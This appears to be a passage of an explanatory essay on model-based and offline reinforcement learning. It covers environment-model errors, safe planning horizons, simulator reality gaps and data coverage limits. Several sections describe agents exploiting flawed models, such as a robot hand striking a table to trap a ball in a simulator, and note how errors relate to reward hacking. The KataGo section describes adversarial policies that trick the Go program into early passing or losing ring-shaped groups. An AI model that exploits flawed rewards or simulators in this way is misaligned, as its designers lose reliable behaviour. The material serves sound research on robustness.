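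A planner can still choose the best policy when its environment model ranks other policies in the wrong order. Suppose the good turn at junction A is worth 2 points in reality but 3 in the model, while the good turn at junction B is worth 2 in both. One policy takes the good turn at A half the time and never at B, so it earns 1 point in reality and 1.5 in the model. Another never takes the good turn at A but takes the one at B 60% of the time, so it earns 1.2 in both. The model ranks these two policies in the wrong order, but it still gives the highest value to the best policy, which always takes both good turns.

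The paper also shows a one-way link from model errors to reward hacking. Whenever an environment model reverses the ranking of two policies, a second reward exists that reverses the same ranking in the real world. For each state and action, this reward equals the worse policy's discounted number of visits minus the better policy's. A reversed ranking alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the reward or the environment model is wrong.

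The link holds in only one direction. Suppose one reward gives a robot a point whenever it turns left, and another gives it a point whenever it turns right. The two rewards rank "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But no error in the environment model could reverse either reward's ranking of these two policies, because the points for a turn do not depend on where the robot is.

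For rewards, a small, fixed set of reasonably varied policies guarantees that a different but safe reward exists. The paper shows by counterexample that the same conditions do not guarantee a different but safe environment model. The counterexample is harmless, because its three policies are so clearly separated that every environment model ranks them correctly. It is not yet known what would guarantee a different but safe model in general.

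### The safe horizon

Tiny reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if p beats q by more than ε in reality and q beats p by more than ε in the environment model. In that case, the errors in the two predicted returns must add up to more than 2ε. The simulation lemma limits each error to B, so no such reversal can occur if B is at most ε. Solving B = ε for the effective horizon gives

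H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| One-step error δ | Longest safe effective horizon | Discount factor γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 | 0.999 |

Reducing the error a hundredfold extends the safe horizon only about tenfold. The warehouse robot needed an effective horizon of 1,000 steps to give much weight to a flat battery. At that horizon, the guarantee would require a one-step error of about one in a million.

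The limit is this severe partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the largest possible return grows with the horizon. A reversal of 1 is 9% of the largest return at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the designer tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the largest return, the same lemma gives a limit of 1 + 1/(9δ), which is 12 steps when the error δ is 0.01 and 1,112 steps when it is 0.0001.

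The formula also assumes rewards between 0 and 1. The warehouse rewards span about 60 points, from a collision to a delivery, so a tolerance of 1 in the formula means 60 points in the warehouse. At an error of 0.01, the formula rules out reversals of more than 10 points only if the effective horizon is less than five seconds.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The formula describes the worst case. The paper gives an example that reaches the limit exactly, in which a machine earns 1 point for every step it keeps working. One action is safe, the other breaks the machine permanently with probability δ, and the environment model swaps their effects. In practice, a model's errors are unlikely to fall exactly where they do the most harm, so the loss may be much smaller.

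Measuring δ is also difficult, because it is the worst error over every state and action, including those that never appear in the records. Total variation distance also does not depend on how far apart two states are. If the robot always stops at 2.000 metres and the environment model always predicts 2.001, the two distributions do not overlap, so δ is 1 and the formula allows an effective horizon of only 2. The theorem covers only finite sets of states, in which a designer could treat both positions as the same square. Even then, a small error that crosses a boundary between squares counts as much as a large one.

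The largest omission is the harm a short horizon can do. The guarantee concerns returns calculated with the chosen γ, which may not be the returns the designer cares about. A planner with an effective horizon of 11 steps could rank every policy almost perfectly by that measure and still let the battery run flat. A longer horizon includes more of the consequences that matter but relies on less trustworthy predictions.

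*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reports that Jiang and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2015 and showed that planners should use a shorter effective horizon when data are scarce. The safe-horizon formula supports the same conclusion and suggests how slowly the horizon can grow as data accumulate. When an environment model estimates probabilities by counting outcomes, its error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Doubling the safe horizon requires cutting the error to about a quarter, which takes about 16 times as much data.

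The experiments in *HaM-World* fit this pattern, although its planner limits the length of the plan instead of lowering γ. The planner simulates a few steps and adds a learned estimate of the return after them. Extending the plan beyond a point between 6 and 14 steps reduced the return on three of the four tasks tested, while each decision took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

### Accurate predictions and poor decisions

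Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found that planning with whichever environment model predicts best can fail badly. In the TwoRoom task, an agent has to reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three trained versions of an environment model called LeWorldModel: one released by its original developers and two from Singh's own attempts to reproduce it.

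| Version | One-step accuracy | Goals reached, 25 frames away | Goals reached, 100 frames away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's corrected version | Best | 94% | 26% |
| Original release | Middle | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's earlier version | Worst | 78% | 80% |

For nearby goals, the more accurate versions succeeded more often, but each test had only 50 episodes, so these differences could be due to chance. For distant goals, the least accurate version did best by far. The other two finished farther from the goal, on average, than an agent that moved at random.

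The evidence comes from one simple environment, and Singh trained each version only once. The distant goals were also unusual, because only recordings in which the original data-collecting policy ran out of time were long enough to supply them. But the gap between 80% and 26% is too large to attribute to the small number of episodes.

The explanation may lie partly in how the planner scores its plans. Sommer and Schilling obtained similar results on the same task with a conventional planner and an environment model of the same design. Their planner reached 84.0% of the near goals and 13.3% of the distant ones. It looked 25 steps ahead, so a plan for a distant goal ended well before the goal. It scored each plan by the straight-line distance from the plan's endpoint to the goal in the network's internal coordinates. When Sommer and Schilling replaced this distance with a learned estimate of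 the number of steps remaining, success on distant goals rose to 73.0%.

They also prove that accurate prediction does not make such distances meaningful. Stretching an internal coordinate and adjusting the rest of the network to compensate leaves every prediction exactly as accurate, but may make a different goal appear closer.

Scoring is only part of the explanation, however. With PLDM, a second environment model, the learned estimate did not help on distant goals (49.3% against 52.0%). If straight-line distance fails because it ignores the wall, goals in the agent's own room should be easier to reach than equally distant goals in the other room. Singh tested this with pairs of such goals. The earlier version reached more goals in the same room, but the corrected version reached 14.5% in the same room and 20.9% in the other.

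Another reason for the mismatch is that many prediction errors do not affect the decision. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested this in a small grid where an agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that described the state, six mattered, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six did not, such as the position of a wandering object. The researchers added controlled amounts of noise to the predictions of the true rules.

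Two of the resulting environment models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner succeeded 97% of the time with the model whose noise affected only irrelevant numbers, but 37% of the time with the model whose noise mostly affected relevant ones. Across 55 environment models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, where −1 would mean that more error always went with less success. For error in the relevant numbers alone, it was −0.84. When the planner looked further ahead, errors in the relevant numbers became more damaging, while errors in the irrelevant numbers remained harmless.

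Which model errors matter depends on the task. In the original task, a colour had no role, and noise in predicting it did not affect success. In a second version, the colour showed which of two goals was safe and which was a trap, and the noise reduced success from 97% to 82%.

The experiment's design partly produced this result, because the planner used only the six relevant numbers and had a table of their exact values. A real planner may also respond to irrelevant details. In addition, only seven of the 55 environment models were learned, and the other 48 were the true rules with noise added. Neither measure of error reliably ranked the seven learned models, and the model with the lowest relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time.

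A learned environment model can have small average errors and still make planning fail. Wang and colleagues trained another model on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key to the door. Its average errors were small, but it did not predict that picking up the key would leave the agent carrying it. The model therefore predicted that every plan to go through the door would fail, so the agent circled in the first room and never succeeded. A warehouse team should therefore measure errors separately at the events that decide outcomes, such as grasps, dockings and near collisions.

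MuZero avoids some irrelevant detail by learning to predict only rewards, values and likely moves. However, Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by He and colleagues, who found that MuZero's environment model was accurate on the trajectories it had trained on but much less accurate for unfamiliar policies. To find a policy better than past behaviour, a planner needs accurate predictions about those unfamiliar policies.

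### Short plans and frequent replanning

The simplest remedy is to plan a few steps, take the first action, observe the result and plan again. Each observation replaces a predicted state with a real one, so errors don't carry over from one plan to the next. With a one-step error of 0.01, the predicted and real runs match through all six steps of a six-step plan at least 94% of the time.

Replanning doesn't help if the environment model makes the same mistake each time. The agent that never learned to expect the key replanned after every move and still went in circles. Replanning also can't undo a collision. A short plan also needs a good estimate of how valuable its final state is, so part of the difficulty moves from the environment model to that estimate. For example, the robot will still run out of power if the estimate ignores its battery.

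### Penalising disagreement

A planner can also use several environment models, trained from different starting points or on different samples of the records. The less data the models have about a situation, the more their predictions should differ. Suppose five models predict that a shortcut will earn 9, 2, 8, 1 and 5 points, and all predict about 4 for the usual route. The shortcut has the higher average, 5, but its predictions have a standard deviation of 3.2. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the shortcut scores 1.8 and the planner chooses the usual route, which still scores about 4.

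This remedy targets errors caused by a lack of data, but it misses any error that all the networks share. If no record shows a gripper closing beside a cube, all five may wrongly predict a successful grasp. The designer must also judge how large to make the penalty. A large one keeps the robot on familiar routes even when the shortcut is better. A curiosity bonus instead encourages the robot to try unfamiliar routes. Pessimism matters more when the learner cannot add to its existing records.

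### Collecting data where the planner goes

Collecting data from the planner's own behaviour targets the errors in the environment model that the planner exploits. Sommer and Schilling ran their trained planner on the cube task and recorded what happened, including the failures. They retrained the environment model on those recordings and then retrained the planner. The failure rate fell from 7.3% to 5.0% with LeWorldModel and from 14.7% to 6.7% with PLDM. Success rates are harder to interpret because doing nothing already counted as success in 56% of these tasks.

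Sommer and Schilling tried two rounds of this and reported whichever did better on separate validation tasks. False grasps became much less common with LeWorldModel, but the procedure did not eliminate exploitation. A retrained planner may find a different error, so the team has to keep checking its failures. The method also needs real failures to learn from, which is acceptable when the failure is a dropped parcel but not when it is a collision with a forklift.

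### Planning only when it beats the existing policy

A warehouse that already has a working policy can keep it unless a plan's predicted return is higher by a safe margin, which the simulation lemma provides. Each prediction is wrong by at most B, so a plan is truly better if its predicted return exceeds the existing policy's by more than 2B. If the team has measured the existing policy's return in the real warehouse, only the plan's return is uncertain, and a margin of B is enough. With rewards between 0 and 1, a one-step error of 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, these margins are 2 points and 1 point.

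Since B is rarely known, *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses a practical substitute. Its planner searches for a promising sequence of eight actions, then simulates both that sequence and the existing policy's sequence four more times. It uses the plan only if the plan's average return exceeds the policy's by more than twice the standard deviation of the policy's simulated returns. The new simulations matter because the search selected the plan partly for its lucky results.

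On three difficult manipulation tasks, agents trained with this rule succeeded 53% of the time on average, compared with 32% when they always followed the planner while it was active. The base agent, which had no planner, succeeded 8% of the time, but the full method also added an exploration bonus, so planning may not account for all of the gain. The rule raised success from 29% to 75% on assembly but slightly lowered it, from 53% to 49%, on inserting an object by hand.

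These figures measure the effect of planning on training, because Tran and Yu used the planner only to collect experience and tested the learned policy without it. They also compared the rule with unrestricted planning from identical simulator states, which is closer to what an operator would need to know, and found that the rule preserved successful behaviour better. But the four fresh simulations use the same environment model as the original search. If that model predicts success for a grasp that would miss, it will probably do so in all four simulations, and the plan will pass the test.

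## Training in a simulator and acting in the world

A simulator is an environment model that engineers program, usually from known physics, instead of training a network on recorded data. The *reality gap*, the difference between the simulator and the real system, can make a policy much less successful in use than in training. *UniBYD* (2025), which presents a method for teaching robots to handle objects, reports success rates above 95% in simulation and an average of 62% on the real robot.

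### Two uses of a simulator

In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) separates two uses of simulators that people often confuse. A *digital twin* is a near replica of the real system, and the team deploys the policy trained in it. A *vibe simulator* captures only the essential dynamics, and the team discards the policy trained in it. The team uses a vibe simulator to test the whole procedure, from collecting data to evaluating the result, before trying it on the real system. Jiang once suggested building a simulator for a wireless network, and a collaborator objected that modelling how the beams reflect would be a huge research project. The collaborator was thinking of a digital twin, but Jiang wanted only a simple test of the procedure.

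A digital twin has to be accurate in every state the policy will reach. In return, the team can ignore real-world limits on experiments, for example by restarting the robot from any square of a difficult corridor. A vibe simulator can be much cruder, but it has to reproduce those limits. If the warehouse will supply only a week of records from the day shift, the team should train only on a simulated week of day shifts. A procedure that fails this test is probably not worth trying in the warehouse, though one that passes may still fail there. Jiang reports that students who apply standard algorithms to new problems often need weeks to get a first working version, and this work takes far fewer resources in simulation. Jiang also admits to some "armchair theorizing", since successes are scarce in fields where nobody can build a digital twin.

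The failures below mostly concern digital twins, because a wrong detail in a vibe simulator never reaches the real robot.

### Wrong physics, delays and hidden state

If the simulated floor is always dry, the robot learns to brake late, and on wet mornings it slides past the loading bay. An error that stays in the same direction indicates that the simulator's physics is wrong. To check, the team can send the same fixed list of motor commands to the simulated and real robots and measure how far their paths diverge. A fixed list is better than a running policy because a policy would react to the error and partly hide it.

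*SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran the same policies in matched simulated and real episodes of a robot arm moving objects. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 pairs of episodes the policy succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 it succeeded only in reality. One policy put an object into a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but 3 of 9 real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. Comparisons between policies in simulation still held on the real arm. This suggests that simulation can help in choosing among a few finished policies, but it is weaker evidence that simulation is reliable for training, which compares far more policies.

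Delays missing from the simulator can make a policy fail even when the simulated physics is right. Gammelli and colleagues describe a drone whose flight controller runs about 200 times a second, its planner 10 times a second and its map updates twice a second. If the warehouse robot's map is half a second old, a forklift moving at 3 metres a second is 1.5 metres from where the map places it. A policy trained with instant updates will cut across the forklift's path. Errors caused by delay grow with speed, and the robot may weave because each correction arrives late. If the simulator lacked sensor noise, the robot twitches when it and everything around it should be still. Adding the suspected delay or noise to the simulator should reproduce the fault there.

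A simulator also contains information that the real robot's sensors can't detect. Suppose the policy receives the position of every forklift, including those behind racks. In training it learns to wait for hidden forklifts, but on the real floor it doesn't receive their positions and drives into the crossing. The sign of this problem is that situations with identical sensor readings end differently. If the policy depends on the hidden positions, removing them from its inputs should lower its success in simulation too. A common compromise is to give hidden information only to the *critic*, a network that estimates returns during training and isn't used after deployment. The policy then learns from better estimates without depending on information it won't have, though choosing well when part of the state is hidden still takes more computation.

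### Conditions that change later

A simulator that is accurate on the first day can be wrong three months later because the real environment has changed. For example, a supplier might switch to glossy wrapping that reflects the laser scanner's beam, so the robot misjudges where parcels are. The robot's success rate then falls from a good starting level, often on the date of some change in the building. An older policy that used to work will also fail on the new parcels, which rules out a fault in the latest round of training.

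### People who adapt to the policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship measured under one government policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour in response to the new policy. For example, if unemployment has been low whenever inflation was high, a government may try to reduce unemployment by raising inflation. But workers and firms will come to expect the inflation and set wages accordingly, and the old relationship will disappear. This argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, applies to any simulator that models people.

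Suppose the warehouse's records come from an older policy that sometimes pushed ahead at crossings, so forklift drivers had learned to wait for the robot 90% of the time. Engineers build simulated drivers from these records and train a new policy among them. The new policy always stops for a driver who does not wait. Each stop takes 10 seconds, so in the simulator the robot loses an average of 1 second per crossing. Once real drivers learn that the robot always stops, they wait only 20% of the time, and the average loss rises to 8 seconds.

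The simulated drivers matched the records perfectly, and more records from the same months would not have helped. This failure shows up as delays that grow over days or weeks as drivers adapt to the new policy, then shrink some time after the team restores the old one. A worn floor or a new kind of parcel would cause delays under both policies.

Training the robot among copies of itself requires no records, but the copies may not behave like people. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the Ultimatum game as an example. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. The optimal policy in theory is to accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers they consider unfair. An agent that had learned the game only by playing against copies of itself would make stingy offers and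 lose money when people rejected them.

Training with more varied partners can help. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trained an agent with 16 simulated partners of different styles and skill levels, then tested it with 16 others. But the same procedure produced both groups, so success with the second group is only weak evidence that the agent will work well with people.

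### Opponents who look for weaknesses

Someone who benefits from the robot's mistakes will look for them. A contractor paid by the parcel might discover that a trolley parked at a certain angle makes the robot turn back, leaving the lift free. The overall failure rate might stay tiny, but the failures would cluster around one person or place and follow the same pattern.

The clearest evidence comes from Go, where the rules are an exact model of the environment except for the opponent's moves. A program trained by self-play has played only against opponents like itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see the network's weights, and it made only legal moves.

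The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing time used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers added a rule against early passing, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained another attacker with about 14% of KataGo's training time, and it exploited a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

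These attackers were so bad at Go that human amateurs could beat them. The ring attack was simple enough for a person to learn. One of the researchers, an expert player, used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attacker, but with further training the attacker regained many of its wins. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, attacker and defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, a vision transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The table shows how ring attacks fared. "Search" is the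 number of simulated continuations the defending program used for each move.

| Defence | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
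| Nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search made attacks harder without preventing them. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million continuations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer. The defences also had some effect, and after nine rounds of training the new attacker was nearly harmless against deeper search. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

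In a comment on the blog post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network may have learned a simple local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe. That rule would work in over 99.9% of cases, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. The developer also blamed the convolutional design, but the transformer lost too, so this design can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is another likely cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

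Training against varied opponents can help, but it doesn't guarantee that a policy has no exploitable weakness. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in the video game Street Fighter, an opponent trained to beat a particular agent won about 94% of the time, even when that agent came from league training, which uses a population of rivals. Another option is to optimise the policy against the worst possible opponent. For the warehouse, it would be useful to train an attacker against the finished policy, because ordinary trials would probably miss a weakness that only a determined opponent would expose.

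### Measuring the real system

Engineers can reduce the gap by measuring the real robot and setting the simulator's parameters to match, which they call *system identification*. Suppose the robot takes 0.3 metres to stop from 1 metre a second. A slippery floor could explain this, and so could slow brakes. If the brakes respond after t seconds and then slow the robot at a rate a, the stopping distance from speed v is

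vt + v²/(2a).

A second test, at 2 metres a second, determines both the delay and the deceleration. If the robot stops in 0.8 metres, only a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared fit both results. A team that ran only the first test and assumed the brakes act without delay would have predicted 1.2 metres.

Measuring values such as friction for the simulator takes time on the real robot, and the measurements hold only for the conditions in which the team made them. Tests on a dry floor, for example, can't give the right friction value for a wet floor.

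### Training over a range of conditions

The designer can give each simulated rollout different physical parameters instead of using one best estimate throughout. This method, *domain randomisation*, favours policies that do well across the whole range. *RoboSeek* (2025) tested its effect on four kitchen tasks, such as pouring milk. Policies trained with randomisation succeeded on average 89% of the time in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Without it, the success rate on the real robot fell to 33%.

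The range matters a great deal. Suppose the robot drives down a 60-metre aisle and has 2 metres to stop when it sees a closed gate at the end. It can travel at 0.5, 2 or 3 metres a second. After the 0.2-second delay, its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second squared on a dry floor, 2.5 on a wet one and 0.2 on an oily one. At 3 metres a second it stops in time only on a dry floor, at 2 on a dry or wet floor, and at 0.5 on all three. As before, the robot loses 0.05 points for each second and 50 for a collision. The real floor is wet on 20% of trips and never oily.

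| Floors in training, equally likely | Speed learned | Average cost of a real trip |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 3 m/s | 11.0 points |
| Dry and wet | 2 m/s | 1.5 points |
| Dry, wet and oily | 0.5 m/s | 6.0 points |

A policy trained on the narrow range hits the gate whenever the floor is wet, while one trained on the widest range drives slowly on every trip to guard against oil that isn't there. How often each condition appears in training matters as much as the limits of the range, because the robot would still have chosen 2 metres a second if oil had appeared in fewer than 9% of training rollouts.

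Sensible ranges therefore depend on measurement. Huxiu's *从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026) describes LATENT, a system that taught a humanoid robot to play tennis. Its training varied the ball's bounciness only between 0.71 and 0.79, but air resistance fourfold, from 0.01 to 0.04. Engineers still had to decide which quantities to vary and by how much.

### Adapting during use

A robot that can detect which floor it is on can choose a different speed for each. It can brake briefly at the start of the aisle to measure the grip, then drive at 3 metres a second on a dry floor and 2 on a wet one. If the test takes a second, the average trip loses 1.15 points instead of 1.5. Adding oily floors to the training also no longer slows the robot on dry ones.

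However, adaptation saves only 0.35 points a trip. If the start of the aisle is dry but there is a puddle by the gate, the robot will crash and incur a 50-point penalty. Adaptation is therefore worse than a steady 2 metres a second if this happens on more than about 0.7% of trips. Adaptation also requires the robot to brake as a test. Policies with a memory often fail to seek information deliberately, so a designer may have to program the test brake.

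### Improving a policy that already works

Another remedy restricts what the policy can learn from the simulator. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a multi-fingered robot hand in eight tasks, including pouring a ball and picking up a credit card. The researchers first trained a network on real demonstrations. Given an observation, this network turns random numbers into an action, so different numbers produce different plausible actions. They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning in a simulator to choose the numbers. Training could therefore favour the best actions the network could already produce, and add a small correction for precision, but could not produce entirely new ones.

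The researchers built the simulator from scans of the real scenes, randomised its physical parameters and gave a reward only for success. The average success rate on the real robot rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, and the robot needed 36.8% fewer steps. The best alternative method reached a success rate of 59.5%.

In the same study, a policy that training could change freely scored highly in simulation but did much worse on the real hand. In a ball-pushing task, it learned to exploit the simulator's handling of contact by striking the table hard and trapping the ball, which would have been dangerous on real hardware. Penalising departures from the demonstrations did not solve the problem. On one task, weak penalties still allowed dangerous behaviour, while strong ones preserved the original mistakes. The best compromise succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 30% before training and 100% for the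 restricted method.

Because of this restriction, the robot can improve only on what its demonstrations contain. A policy trained to grasp bottles learned to pick up a carrot 67% of the time, because some of its bottle grasps were already pinches. A policy trained on cups failed because it had no pinches to improve on. Demonstrations of mistakes and recoveries were especially useful. In one test, adding them did not improve the original policy, but after training in the simulator it succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 40% when the extra demonstrations were all good grasps.

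### Staged trials

However much the team simulates, it still has to try the policy in the warehouse, but it can limit the damage by introducing the policy in stages. It might begin in *shadow mode*, in which the new policy proposes actions while the old one stays in control. The new policy could then take over, first for slow runs in an empty aisle, then in one aisle during a quiet shift, and finally in normal work. Shadow mode can reveal bad sensor data and absurd proposals, but not how drivers will respond to the new policy, because they see only the old policy's behaviour. The later stages have to last long enough for drivers to adapt.

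Showing that accidents are rare takes many trials. If the robot collided on 1% of deliveries, it would still have a 5% chance of completing 300 deliveries without a collision. Completing 300 without a collision, which takes about 15 hours, is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. Equally strong evidence for a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 deliveries without a collision, or 1,500 hours.

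Sony tested its table tennis robot, Ace, in increasingly hard trials against people. Ace learned by reinforcement learning and uses nine cameras and an arm with eight joints. In April 2025, it won three of five matches against elite players but lost both matches against professionals, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* adds that people scored mostly with fast topspin shots, a specific weakness of the kind that trials against skilled opponents can expose. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that, after further work, the robot beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026.

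## Learning only from recorded data

In some systems, an untested policy can't be tried even in stages. A hospital, for example, may have only the records of what its doctors did. *Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy from a fixed set of records, without trying any actions itself. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, suggest using it for clinical trials, online teaching and recommendation systems, because these environments include people, who are hard to simulate accurately.

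Normal operation produces recorded data safely and at little extra cost. But this data is harder to learn from than a live system, and it is hard to tell from the data alone whether the learned policy performs well.

### Values for actions nobody tried

Suppose the robot drives along an endless aisle and chooses each second whether to drive slowly or fast. Driving slowly earns 1 point a second, so with γ = 0.9, doing it forever is worth 10 points. Driving fast would lose 1.5 points a second on average because of collisions, but the old policy never drove fast, so the records contain no examples of it.

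Q-learning sets the estimate for slow to 1 plus 0.9 times the higher of the two current estimates. The neural network extrapolates the estimate for fast from data on slow driving alone. Suppose it always rates fast 1 point above slow. Starting from 0 for slow and 1 for fast, the updates raise slow to 1.9, then 3.61, then 5.15, and eventually to 19. Fast ends at 20, so the robot will choose fast, which is untried. The 1-point error about fast has also added 9 points to the estimate for slow.

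If the network's estimate for fast is instead always 1.2 times its estimate for slow, both estimates grow without limit. Each update multiplies the estimate for slow by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and adds 1, so it reaches 14.5 after 10 updates, 574 after 50 and about 27,500 after 100.

More records of slow driving would not help. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 proof that such updates can diverge even with infinite data, exact fitting and a formula that can express the true values. In the aisle, for example, driving fast forever has a true value of −15 points, and driving slowly for one second and then fast forever has a true value of −12.5. The network could represent both values correctly because the first is exactly 1.2 times the second, but updates that start at zero move away from these values.

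Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. In a live system, overrating an action can be useful, because the robot tries it, collides and lowers its estimate. With fixed records the robot can't make this correction, and the maximum in the Bellman equation keeps selecting actions the network overrates, as in the optimiser's curse. Rare actions also cause errors, because a few records give a poor estimate of what usually follows an action. Training also fits the common situations in the records more closely than the ones the new policy would meet.

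Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated one-legged robot. Two agents learned by the same method from the same growing set of records, but only one chose the actions that produced the records. The other did much worse in every trial. In a second test, an agent learned from a million steps by a trained expert. It soon preferred actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar weakness in Atari games, where the existing methods it tested did worse than the policy that produced their data.

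### Measuring coverage

*Coverage* is how far the records include the situations and actions that a policy would meet. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time, discounted like the return, that the new policy spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the records showing that pair. A standard measure is the largest ratio between them:

C = max over s and a of d(s, a) / μ(s, a).

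A lower C means better coverage. If the new policy takes a certain turn on 30% of its steps and that turn appears in 1% of the recorded steps, C is at least 30. If the turn never appears in the records, C is infinite.

Jiang and Xie show that, under assumptions explained in the next part, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of records. A policy with C = 30 therefore needs 30 times as many records as one with C = 1 for the same guarantee.

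Choosing the best policy is harder than evaluating one, because a policy that the data cover poorly may look best by mistake. A method that picks the policy with the highest estimate needs good coverage of every candidate, which may be impossible. If the robot makes 20 two-way choices, as in the difficult corridor, but every sequence of choices leads to a different end point, there are about a million end points. Records spread evenly over them include each one about once in a million runs.

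### When good features are not enough

Designers often describe each state and action by a list of *features*, such as speed and distance to the bay, and estimate value as a weighted sum of them. For a single decision, learning is easy if some weighted sum gives the true value and the records vary all the features. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, as (d/2)ᴴ for d features and H decisions. This holds even if the features can express the value of every policy exactly and the records cover the features as evenly as possible.

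With eight features and 20 steps, their construction has four ordinary positions and a fifth position at each step. The records cover the four ordinary positions evenly and never include the fifth. The features make the fifth position's value half the sum of four values, one for each ordinary position. Those four values are equal, so the fifth position's value is twice each of them. One action leads from any position to the fifth position of the next step, so the doubling repeats at every step. The fifth positions also give rewards, missing from the records, that make the sums consistent.

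The only informative rewards in the records come at the last step, where an ordinary position gives +1 or −1 with nearly equal chances. A policy that starts in the first step's fifth position has a value of 0 if the average reward is exactly zero, but a value of 1 if the average is about one millionth, because that average is doubled 20 times. Telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 4²⁰ records, or about a trillion.

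In this example the features have good coverage, but the ratio C is infinite because the fifth positions never appear in the data. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove that a small C doesn't solve the problem either. In their construction, C is at most 16 for every policy and there are only two candidates for the true values, but the number of records needed still grows at least with the cube root of the number of states.

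The robot in their example can take a known payment or enter a random room from a hidden list. The records sample all rooms equally, including rooms that no policy can reach. The two possible worlds are:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms the robot can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a prize in a reachable room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of a token in an unreachable room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
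| Prizes in the records | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Tokens in the records | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The records don't show what a token is worth. If the known payment is worth 3/8 of a prize, the robot should take it in world 1 and enter a room in world 2, but the overall totals in the records are the same in both worlds. Only repeated visits to the same room can help tell the worlds apart, and these are rare when there are many rooms. Foster and colleagues call this *over-coverage* because the irrelevant rooms hide the information in the relevant ones. They also prove a similar limit for records that come from real policies, where every recorded situation is reachable. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives a case with an unlimited horizon in which no amount of data is enough.

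Several added assumptions remove these limits:

- **The new policy stays close to the recorded one.** In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the bound on the squared error multiplies a mismatch factor from each step. Twenty factors of 1.05 multiply it by 2.7, but twenty factors of 2 multiply it by about a million.
- **Bellman updates never leave the set of value functions the learner can represent.** This is *Bellman completeness*, which the √(C/n) bound above also assumes. Unlike ordinary underfitting, a richer network may not cure a violation, because each function added to the set needs its own update in the set too.
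- **The records cover every possible next state well, compared with its probability after each action.** This is stricter than a small C, but learning then needs only a set of functions that includes the true value.
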